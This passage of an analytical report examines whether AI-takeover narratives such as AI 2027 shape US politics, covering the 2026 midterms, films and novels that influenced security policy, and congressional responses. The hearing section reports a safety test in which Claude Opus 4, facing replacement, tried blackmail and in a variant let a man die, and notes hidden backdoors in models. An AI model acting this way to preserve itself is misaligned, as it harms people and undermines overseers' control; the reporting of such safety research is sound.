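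The Statement shows that a demand for an outright ban can attract a broad coalition, but not how much of that support came from the extinction message. Its preamble lists several dangers, beginning with economic obsolescence and ending with extinction, so a signatory might have been thinking only about jobs. Signing also takes very little effort, and 100,000 signatories would be about 0.04% of American adults even if all were American. The coalition's breadth is more impressive than its size, and that breadth seems to have lasted. Almost a year later, Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, wrote that the backlash to AI was still "creating strange bedfellows".

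Trippenbach and colleagues claim that people who favour regulation don't act on that view. They never denied that people favour it, so the 68% support for a bill to slow AI is weaker evidence against them, because the poll measured opinion and not action.

A candidate who campaigns on existential risk takes a bigger risk. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator who ran in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate, had what Transformer called an "unusually detailed" AI agenda, and the newsletter presented her as a candidate who believes voters care about existential risk. The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* described the AI platform of her rival Abdul El-Sayed, who joined Sanders in calling for regulation and public ownership. Because both candidates ran on AI and many other issues, the result can't show how many votes a warning about extinction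 wins. McMorrow's campaign does show that at least one professional politician thought the subject was worth the risk.

### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on AI, candidates from both parties campaigned on three worries about AI: job losses, electricity bills that people blame on data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Job losses and child safety were also the two themes that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test a year earlier, which covered six themes but not electricity bills.

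The parties' advertising is more informative than voter polls, because campaigns spend their own money on messages they expect to work. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee posts suggested messages online for outside groups to use. Hashim and colleagues reported that these mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. A typical message attacked Republicans for backing $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. On the Republican side, a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their own links to data centres, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

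Few candidates raised the risk of extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention, as a curiosity, a Montana advertisement in which Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, warned that AI might kill everyone. Most campaigns had a strong incentive to find effective messages, and they preferred to talk about bills and tax breaks. The election can't show that voters would have rejected warnings about extinction, because so few candidates tried them.

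Observers disagree about how much AI affected the midterm results. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) says AI didn't seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) argues that AI mattered through other issues, such as the economy and corruption. The polls fit this last view better than The Information's. In late October, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

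The groups spending on the election had an interest in whether AI appeared to matter to voters. Before the vote, AI safety groups insisted that AI was a major election issue, while industry-backed groups said the safety groups were preparing to take credit for wins they hadn't caused. Hashim reported that the safety groups' candidates did very well, and that Leading the Future, the main industry group, lost the only competitive race it entered. These results are weak evidence about voters' views on AI, because a landslide decided so many races for reasons other than AI. In Oklahoma, Leading the Future and its pro-safety rival, Public First, had even planned to support the same candidate, Kevin Hern.

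A small number of committed people can still matter. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said politics is "about stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues compared AI with guns and abortion, which can swing elections even though most voters never rank them among their top concerns. Takeover narratives might therefore affect elections without persuading many voters, by motivating the few who donate, volunteer or run campaigns. Those people could then advertise about electricity bills rather than takeover. This is plausible, but showing it would require finding out what the donors and organisers had read and whether it had changed what they did.

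The clearest votes on AI itself were the more than 30 ballot measures that voters passed to restrict data centres. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors of temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. If that happens, local objections to data centres may do more to slow AI than any warning about extinction has so far.

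Slowing AI this way may not make a takeover less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that everyday concerns will lead to rules that also cover the largest risks, and Hashim expects the new Congress to pass tough safety standards for the most powerful models, if Trump will sign them. But the people who voted against data centres mostly wanted them kept out of their area, and a company can satisfy these voters by building elsewhere. Elon Musk responded to the results by saying that data centres in space were "looking pretty appealing right now".

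## Films and novels that changed national security policy

A takeover narrative can affect policy without changing public opinion if it reaches an official with the power to set policy. Films and novels have reached such officials before, and some of the diaries, memos and directives from those cases are now public.

### WarGames

In *WarGames*, a teenager dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America. He mistakes its war simulation for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and President Ronald Reagan watched it the next evening at Camp David.

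Lawrence Lasker, one of the screenwriters of *WarGames*, recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he set up Reagan's screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Lasker's parents used to have the Reagans to dinner. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked whether it could really happen.

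The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct Reagan's response to the film *WarGames* in a *New York Times* article, *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*. On Wednesday 8 June, Reagan met his national security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He put down his index cards, described the film's plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

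Vessey could answer so quickly because some officials had known about the weakness for years. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham had worked at the NSA and knew how far it had penetrated Soviet systems, so he assumed the Soviets could do the same to American ones. An internal NSA history describes a 1972 test of a Defense Intelligence Agency computer system in which an attacker at a remote terminal took full control.

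The film's plot came partly from the same circle of experts. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer and move around inside it. He sat on the NSA's scientific advisory board and was an old friend of Latham's. When Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether a teenager could plausibly reach NORAD's computer by telephone, he told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Government experts had largely ignored Ware's warning for 16 years before it reached the president through a film he had helped to make.

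On 17 September 1984, 15 months after his question, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), published as the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information, and to protect other sensitive government data in proportion to the threat. It also directed the government to encourage private companies to secure their systems. The NSA's director became "national manager" for the security of government communications and computers, with the power to approve all standards and equipment.

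### How much of the directive came from the film

The directive doesn't mention *WarGames*, but presidential directives seldom explain where an idea came from. The timing can be checked in CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), an early draft of the directive with a cover note dated 7 September 1983. According to the note, Kenneth deGraffenreid, who worked for the National Security Council, had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, President Carter's 1977 order on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than 12 weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey.

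The CIA's officer was most struck by the new order's inclusion of computers, which he thought significantly changed its scope. PD-24 had not specifically addressed computers, according to an untitled CIA comparison of the two orders, which the agency's archive misdates to 1963. The main addition to the old order was therefore computers, the subject Reagan had asked about.

The NSA's history explains the directive without mentioning the film. It describes a dispute left over from the Carter years about which agency should control communications security, and a group of National Security Council staff, led by deGraffenreid, who pushed hard for the NSA. It says their case was strengthened by worries about Soviet eavesdropping inside the United States, poor security at the Moscow embassy, possible break-ins to American computers, and the exposure of the Walker spy ring. The Walker case can't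 have contributed, because the FBI arrested John Walker in May 1985, eight months after Reagan signed the directive. The list evidently reflects some hindsight, so the film's absence from the history is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

Other people were also pressing for action. The Pentagon opened a Computer Security Center at the NSA in January 1981. In the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, had broken into computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and elsewhere. An April 1984 congressional report stressed the need to revise federal guidance on information security, according to testimony that GAO, Congress's auditor, gave to a House subcommittee in June 1985.

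The White House would probably have replaced Carter's order eventually, even without the film. The film probably made the president care about the subject, made the work happen sooner and helped get computers into the draft. A memo linking Vessey's answer in June to deGraffenreid's first meeting in August would make this much more certain. Kaplan describes memos and working groups between the two events, but his chapter on the episode doesn't quote a memo that links them.

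The directive also addressed only the hacking in the film. NORAD's computer nearly starts a nuclear war by itself, and Lasker says the message was that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, told the writers he loved that message, but NSDD-145 does not address it. The danger from the machine itself is the part of the film closest to an AI takeover, and it led to no known order. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised on the film, claims that the government put more people "in the loop" after Reagan saw it, but he offers no evidence. Hacking, by contrast, was a problem that Latham could confirm within a week and that the NSA was eager to take on.

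Congress soon undid much of the directive. Jack Brooks, a Democratic congressman from Texas, objected to giving a spy agency authority over civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress gave most of that responsibility to the National Bureau of Standards. (According to the NSA's history, the directive's main committee did form and the NSA dominated it, contrary to MEL Magazine's claim that it never formed.) Kaplan writes that computer security then disappeared from high-level politics. When real intrusions brought it back under President Clinton, senior officials didn't remember NSDD-145 and were shocked at how vulnerable the country was.

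The film may have had a longer-lasting effect through Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it in hearings and described it as a realistic picture of the threat. The first federal law against hacking followed in 1984, and two years later Congress expanded it into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main federal hacking law. The 414s were probably at least as important, since they had shown lawmakers that teenagers really were hacking.

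### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues cite it as a film that changed public opinion and policy on nuclear weapons. They say it succeeded because many people still remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, so nuclear war didn't feel abstract the way an AI takeover does.

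Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David six weeks before the broadcast and wrote that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). In the rest of the passage, which is quoted less often and appears in Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy*, he wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy.

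By 18 November, Reagan was treating *The Day After* as a public relations problem. He called it "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and wrote, "we're going to take it over". His secretary of state, George Shultz, argued on ABC straight after the broadcast that the film showed why the government's approach was right. The White House also prepared for calls from the public, and Reagan Library's *Response to the Movie "The Day After"* (1983) includes a form on which staff counted the callers, with a script thanking them for their time.

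Reagan didn't change course that week. On 23 November, three days after the broadcast, new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. But he softened his tone towards Moscow in January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev eliminating all land-based intermediate-range missiles. Admirers of the film often connect it with that treaty.

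Nicholas Meyer, the director of *The Day After*, has said that Reagan never sent him a telegram about the film. According to a well-known story, Reagan sent one after a summit with Gorbachev, telling Meyer that his film had played a part.

Several other events could explain Reagan's change of tone. A 1982 briefing outline prepared for him estimated that a massive Soviet attack could kill 80 million Americans if the country had no civil defence (National Security Archive, *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*). In November 1983, Soviet intelligence may have mistaken a NATO exercise called Able Archer for preparations for a real attack. According to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan later weighed the evidence of Soviet fear and concluded that "maybe they are scared of us". A treaty also required a Soviet leader who wanted one, and Kaplan treats the arrival of such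 a leader as an important part of Reagan's change of mind.

Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan had formed his views long before and watched films for entertainment. As a loyal former aide, Weinberg has reason to say this, since the alternative makes Reagan look impressionable. But he accepts that *WarGames* stayed on Reagan's mind, and his account fits the diary. *The Day After* most likely made Reagan feel more strongly about something he already believed.

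*The Day After* didn't change public opinion much either. Two 1985 studies, one by psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak and the other by political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found only limited change in viewers' attitudes, possibly because most Americans already thought a nuclear war would be terrible and the film didn't show which policy would prevent one. Supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence could both feel vindicated by it, as Reagan did.

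### Spy novels and the Secret Service Bureau

The oldest well-documented case is also the most troubling, because the officials who took the stories seriously were largely wrong. The popular British novelist William Le Queux specialised in stories about German plots against Britain. The *Daily Mail* serialised his *The Invasion of 1910* in 1906 and had him send the German army through towns where it hoped to sell more papers. In *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), he described a vast network of German agents in Britain and insisted the book was based on fact.

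Readers began writing to Le Queux about waiters, barbers and tourists they suspected of being spies. He passed such reports to his friend Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section. In 1909, Edmonds presented his evidence to a government committee under the war secretary, Richard Haldane. The number of suspected cases had risen from 5 in 1907 to 47 in 1908. Edmonds took this as a sign of growing German activity, but you would also expect a rise if more people were reading about spies.

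Lord Esher, a member of the committee, thought Edmonds was a poor witness who was obsessed with spies. The committee still concluded that Germany had an extensive espionage system in Britain, and recommended a Secret Service Bureau, which began work that October. Its two halves became MI5 and MI6. Historians have since found that Germany had only a small number of agents in Britain, mostly inept and interested in the navy, and no large network of spies preparing for an invasion.

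The stories weren't the only reason the government created the bureau. It also wanted better intelligence about German shipbuilding, and some organisation of this kind would probably have appeared before 1914 anyway. MI5 also proved useful, catching real German agents during the war. But the case shows how a story can prompt reports that then seem to confirm it, as Le Queux's novels did.

Edmonds and Latham were each connected to the people behind the story they were checking. Edmonds had mostly letters as evidence, while Latham's agency had independent evidence. By 1983 it had broken into other countries' systems and taken part in tests on American ones.

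### Two presidents who were already worried

Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York. Bill Clinton read it in early 1998 and asked officials to assess whether such an attack was credible. In April, a group of scientists met him at the White House and recommended stockpiling drugs and vaccines. In May he announced a plan that included a stockpile, and signed new directives on terrorism and on protecting vital infrastructure. He then asked Congress for nearly $300 million more.

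This resembles the *WarGames* case, except that Clinton's government was already working on the problem. A Japanese cult had killed 13 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and Iraq had admitted that year to making biological weapons. Clinton had signed an earlier order on terrorism a few months after the Tokyo attack, and Congress had passed a law in 1996 to train cities to respond to chemical and biological attacks. The novel may have increased funding and made biological weapons a higher priority for Clinton.

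The evidence is weaker still for the only pre-2025 case about AI. On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a Russian submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

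Many people have since retold Reed's account as if the Tom Cruise film had produced America's AI policy, which he did not claim. He also described Biden seeing fake images of himself and his dog, and hearing how a computer could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. The dates don't support the popular version either. The film opened in the United States on 12 July 2023. On 21 July, when the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, it said it was already developing an executive order. Such an order takes more than nine days to draft, and Biden had already met the heads of leading AI companies in May.

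Biden may have pushed his staff harder after seeing the film, and Reed was in a position to know. But Reed didn't identify any sentence in the order that would have been different without the film. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The Pentagon as a reader

P. W. Singer and August Cole wrote *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a novel about a war between the United States and China, partly to influence the American military. Its hundreds of endnotes show that the weapons in it exist or are in development. Early in the war, American equipment fails because China has tampered with the chips inside it. Senior officers recommended the book, it appeared on military reading lists, and Singer and Cole briefed officials on its themes.

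No single order is as closely linked to *Ghost Fleet* as NSDD-145 is to *WarGames*. The novel's clearest effect was on how the military uses fiction. In 2016 the Marine Corps ran a workshop in which marines wrote science fiction about future wars, and Singer and Cole later wrote similar stories for military clients through a company called Useful Fiction. Many claims about the novel's influence come from Singer and Cole, who now sell the method. The Pentagon was already worried about China and foreign chips when the book came out, so it's hard to tell how much officers learned from the story and how much they just liked seeing their concerns in a thriller.

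In 2025, the Pentagon disputed Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, which follows American officials during the roughly 18 minutes after someone launches a nuclear missile at Chicago. The officials fire two interceptors. One fails to deploy properly and the other misses, and a character complains that $50 billion has bought a coin toss. The film puts the chance of success at 61%.

Bloomberg obtained an internal Missile Defense Agency memo dated 16 October 2025, about a week before the film reached Netflix. The agency wrote that its interceptors had hit their targets in every test for more than a decade, and that the memo was meant to keep leaders from being surprised if the subject came up. The film's writer, Noah Oppenheim, and several outside experts stood by the film's version. The agency had run only a handful of tests in that decade, under conditions it chose. Over the whole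 programme, a little more than half of the intercept attempts had succeeded, close to the figure in the film.

This can happen when an agency has to check a story that criticises it. In 1983, the honest answer to Reagan's question also gave the NSA more power, whereas the Missile Defense Agency would have gained nothing by telling the defence secretary that a thriller's numbers were about right.

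### What the cases have in common

| Work | Was the decision-maker already worried? | Could staff check the question? | Did they say the problem was real? | Was an order within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WarGames* | About nuclear war, not hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rewriting Carter's |
| *The Day After* | Yes | No specific question | – | No |
| Le Queux's novels | Yes | Yes, but they did it badly | Yes, mostly wrongly | Yes |
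| *The Cobra Event* | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | Yes | No specific question on record | – | Yes, already in progress |
| *A House of Dynamite* | Unclear | Yes | No | – |

A specific question is probably the most useful of these conditions. Judging by his diary and Weinberg's memories, Reagan found *The Day After* more upsetting than *WarGames*, but it left him with nothing to ask Vessey because everyone already agreed that a nuclear war would be dreadful. *WarGames* raised a question that one official could answer in a week, and the answer implied something the government could do.

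Writing a directive takes many months and a lot of meetings, and a president's interest may not last that long. Staff who already have a draft, or an old order they want to replace, can act while the president is still interested. They can also use that interest for their own purposes, as the NSA's supporters seem to have done in 1983.

Takeover narratives meet these conditions only in part. A minister who has read *AI 2027* could ask whether foreign spies could steal a leading company's model, and security staff could investigate and report back. She could also ask whether a future AI would pretend to be loyal while plotting against its makers. Researchers can test today's models for deception, but not a system that doesn't exist yet. The response to *WarGames* suggests that the government would act on the risk of theft.

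Selection bias also seriously limits what we can learn from these cases, because people remember them for what happened afterwards. The Reagans watched films at Camp David on Friday and Saturday nights throughout his presidency, so he must have seen hundreds, but only *WarGames* is credited with prompting a directive. Storytellers, lobbyists and journalists all like to cite the successes. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "the WarGames Effect" for when a film scares people into preventing the future it depicts. One of his examples is *Contagion* (2011), whose scientific advisers hoped to alert people to the danger of a pandemic, but the United States was badly unprepared for one nine years later.

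To find out how often films change policy, a researcher would have to list everything a president watched and then look for questions, memos and orders that followed, including the many cases where there were none. Compiling the list is feasible. A Gizmodo writer who covered *The Day After* was going through Reagan's diary because he was trying to list every film that American presidents have watched in office, from Woodrow Wilson onwards.

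## US political leaders' responses to AI 2027 and related warnings

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior American politician to say he has read *AI 2027*. He mentioned it once, in passing, in a May 2025 interview. Five weeks later, members of a House committee asked several questions about losing control of AI, but nobody mentioned *AI 2027*.

Politicians can respond to a warning about AI takeover by reading it, citing it by name, asking about the danger, proposing a measure against it, or acting, which here means making or shaping government policy. These responses can come in any order, and someone can propose a law without having read any takeover narrative. The table shows how far each person went and what they referred to.

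| Politician | Furthest step | What they referred to |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, vice president | Read | "The paper" by an earlier podcast guest |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi, Democratic congressman | Proposed | *The Matrix* and Anthropic's safety tests |
| Seth Moulton, Democratic congressman | Proposed | His own 2023 article on AI in warfare |
| Jill Tokuda, Democratic congresswoman | Asked | A witness's testimony |
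| Neal Dunn, Republican congressman | Asked | A witness's newsletter |
| Nathaniel Moran, Republican congressman | Asked | Nothing specific |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | Proposed | Experts he didn't name |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | Acted, for lighter regulation | "Doomer" forecasts in general |
| Donald Trump, president | Acted, for lighter regulation | Apocalypse warnings in general |

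Nobody in the table, Vance included, used the title *AI 2027* in the statements that put them there.

### Vance's interview with Douthat

Vance and Douthat spoke while both were in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *In new interview, JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). The *New York Times* published the interview on 21 May, less than seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

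When Douthat asked Vance how much the downsides of AI worried him, Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs. He pointed out that the number of bank tellers had grown after cash machines arrived, and he thought truck drivers might end up with safer and better-paid work. He was more worried about almost everything outside the economy. He said technology had made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other, and that he had discussed this with the pope that day. He could also imagine a world in which cybersecurity had collapsed, nobody's bank account was safe, and AI was interfering with communications from space.

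Vance then said he was "worried about this stuff" and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he hadn't listened to the podcast. He almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo had discussed as Douthat's guest six days earlier. Douthat replied that anyone who had read it had got the gist, and moved on without asking what Vance thought of it.

The 80,000 Hours video plays these words just after Floyd says the world listened to Kokotajlo, including politicians in Washington. In that context, Vance seems worried about the scenario. In the interview, though, "this stuff" came straight after the remarks about bank accounts and space, and none of the dangers he had listed involved an AI with its own goals. He may also have worried about such an AI, but he didn't say so.

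Douthat's last question on the subject was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way, short of "the ultimate Skynet scenario" (Skynet is the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films). Vance said twice that he didn't know. He raised the possibility that China would not pause too, leaving Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Readers disagree about whether this answer shows some openness to a pause or mainly a fear of losing the race to China.

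Vance didn't say whether he would want a pause if China agreed to one. But officials could investigate the question he raised, much as Latham investigated Reagan's. Intelligence agencies could assess whether China would pause, and engineers could work out how each country might check whether the other had paused. It isn't publicly known whether Vance asked anyone to do this.

Vance also assumed in his answer that the Chinese government would control its own AI. In the race ending of *AI 2027* it doesn't, and the Chinese system makes a deal with the American one without either government knowing. Vance may have disagreed with that part, forgotten it or never reached it. His remark is good evidence that he opened the scenario, but weak evidence of how much he took in. He had an unusual reason to be curious, since an unnamed vice president wins the 2028 presidential election in the slowdown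 ending.

### Vance's record before and after

In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* came out, Vance told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If the scenario changed his view of policy, his later statements should differ from that speech.

US political leaders have mostly not responded to AI 2027 and related warnings with policy. In an interview with Glenn Beck, who had also interviewed Kokotajlo, Vance said the government was going "full pedal to the metal" and couldn't follow Europe in regulating, according to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He told Beck that many people think of AI as a chatbot that helps students write papers, but he worried about AI that helps China design new weapons and aim its missiles better. He said he didn't want America to arrive at a future battle with muskets and find the Chinese carrying M-16s.

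Vance also estimated America's lead over China at "probably 12 months, maybe two years" in hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. He thought this left no room for a short pause, since America was "not very far ahead at all" and might never regain its edge if China caught up. In *AI 2027*, the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 when America's lead is only two months. Vance's estimate is at least six times as long, which would seem to leave room for a short pause.

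Vance has looked to the Catholic Church on the ethics of AI. In the Rome interview he said that the American government wasn't equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. A year later the pope published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching) about human dignity in the age of AI. Vance, who had read only "bits and pieces" and some of the coverage, told NBC News that what he had read "sounds very profound" (America Magazine, 2026). In remarks quoted by Gizmodo, he said AI raises questions about how people interact, what skills workers need, and how countries fight wars.

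In a speech to Air Force Academy graduates, Vance also said he wanted to "endorse" what Pope Leo had said about AI and warfare, according to OSV News. He told them that "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines." *WarGames* makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. Vance's rule concerns weapons that do what their owners intend, and wouldn't by itself stop an AI company from losing control of a model.

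Vance has said more in public about the pope's document, which he had only partly read, than about AI 2027, which he said he had read. This may be partly because a Catholic politician gains more from agreeing with the pope than with a former OpenAI employee.

Vance's most alarmed remarks came in September 2026, on a podcast hosted by the Christian broadcaster Bryce Crawford. Asked about the end times, he said that some AI companies gave off "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy", according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model had made him very uncomfortable. Axios thinks he may have meant a funeral that fans held in 2025 for one of Anthropic's models. He also called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". These are objections to people treating AI as a person, and they would apply even if AI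 never became powerful.

Axios contrasted the tone of these comments with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. Vance may be more concerned than he can say publicly while he speaks for the administration, but private concern wouldn't help show that the scenario affected policy. Even on jobs, a subject he discusses often, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance's AI Doctrine* (2026) found it unclear how his views might translate into policy.

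### The House hearing of 25 June 2025

The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party discussed AI for an hour and 40 minutes on 25 June 2025. Nobody mentions *AI 2027* or Kokotajlo in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Yudkowsky and Soares's book did not come out until almost three months later.

Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, did use a takeover story in the hearing, from the 1999 film *The Matrix*. He opened with posters and clips showing a stroke patient whom AI had helped to speak again, a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. Then he played a scene from the film in which, he explained, the last of humankind fights "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He said "the nightmare scenario should be a wake-up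 call for Congress."

In the same passage, Krishnamoorthi warned that China wanted to dominate AGI and would use it to watch and suppress Americans. He moved directly to this danger from the different one of an AI that obeys nobody. He probably used the film to explain a worry he already had, rather than getting the worry from it, since someone had to pick the clip and fit it into a prepared speech.

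Krishnamoorthi then announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. He said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it is safe". He called this common sense, but didn't explain how anyone would know that an AI is safe. A law that requires alignment would need a test that can reliably tell honest answers from ones that only look honest, which OpenBrain doesn't have in *AI 2027*.

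His other AI bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, was further along. He and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced it that same day. It would bar the federal government from using Chinese and Russian models, a rule that would be much easier to enforce because an official can look up who made a model.

#### What the witnesses said

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who runs government affairs at the AI Policy Network, gave the committee its clearest account of loss of control. He said America was in two races, the familiar one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, America should consider a narrow dialogue with China about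 limits on superintelligence, provided the two countries could find ways to verify them. This proposal addresses Vance's worry about America pausing alone.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that powerful AI could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic had given the White House the same dates in March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out with a similar timeline.

Clark also described a test in which Anthropic had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model was given emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs it tried to blackmail him. Clark said that models from every major company behaved similarly when tested, but that Anthropic had created an extreme situation and hadn't seen this behavior in the real world.

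The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, worried instead that America might tie itself in knots "worrying about all the things that could happen", and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation. When the Republican Dusty Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, Mahnken said "Absolutely". Clark disagreed and compared AI safety to the airbags and seat belts that make people willing to buy cars.

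#### What the members asked

Fourteen members spoke, and four asked about AI acting beyond human control. Krishnamoorthi and Dunn asked about Anthropic's experiments. Krishnamoorthi described a version in which an AI could let a man die to avoid being replaced, and Clark confirmed that the AI had done so. Dunn had read about the blackmail test in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies look for this behaviour and publish what they find. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that developers can hide such behaviour in a model and that it is very hard to detect. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

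Tokuda came closest to asking about an AI takeover. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Vance left this possibility out of his answer to Douthat. Tokuda had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

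Moran asked about automated AI research, which drives the plot of *AI 2027*. He understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and write their own rules, sometimes in ways people couldn't control, and he asked how America could make the most of this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark answered that nobody would want an AI that occasionally tries blackmail to be the one designing its successor. Moran also asked which line America must not allow China to cross. Beall answered that the danger starts when any country's AGI-level system can build its successors. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line, then repeated that America had to win the race.

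Agent-4 crosses that line when it begins designing Agent-5. But researchers had discussed self-improving AIs for decades, and Moran didn't say where he had come across the idea, so it may not have come from the scenario.

Other members used the language of AI risk for different purposes. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, thought the first country to build superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. He wanted an effort with the urgency of the Manhattan Project, and spent most of his time on electricity supply. Moulton called for an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the most extreme uses of AI. His main concern was autonomous weapons, which he had written about in the *Boston Globe* two years earlier. Ro Khanna, another Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk AI. Clark thought it was too early to require them,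 because companies and government first had to agree on the tests.

Johnson told Beall that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", then asked whether putting data centres abroad was risky. His attention had shifted, but his policy goals had not obviously changed.

#### After the hearing

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that the members had shown a grasp of the subject that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". The article was cautiously optimistic that this interest would last longer than the burst in spring 2023, but admitted that this might be wishful thinking. It also noted that Congress seemed about to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

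The votes on that ban give some idea of how much the concern mattered. The ban was part of a huge budget bill that the House had passed in May with support from almost every Republican, including Dunn, Johnson and Moran. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who also voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the ban was in it. At the hearing, Clark and Moulton both wanted states to be able to set their own rules if Congress passed none. Six days later the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Senators had many reasons, including children's safety and states' rights, and Transformer had reported Republican opposition to the ban before the vote.

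### Senators and other Democrats

Some politicians outside the committee were also paying more attention to AI that summer. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, wrote that "we are still underreacting on AI", and Senator Chris Murphy had published a similar warning a week earlier. In the passages Transformer quotes, Buttigieg mentions physical dangers, jobs, wealth and democracy, and compares the coming change to a much faster Industrial Revolution. Someone could reach that view without reading a takeover story.

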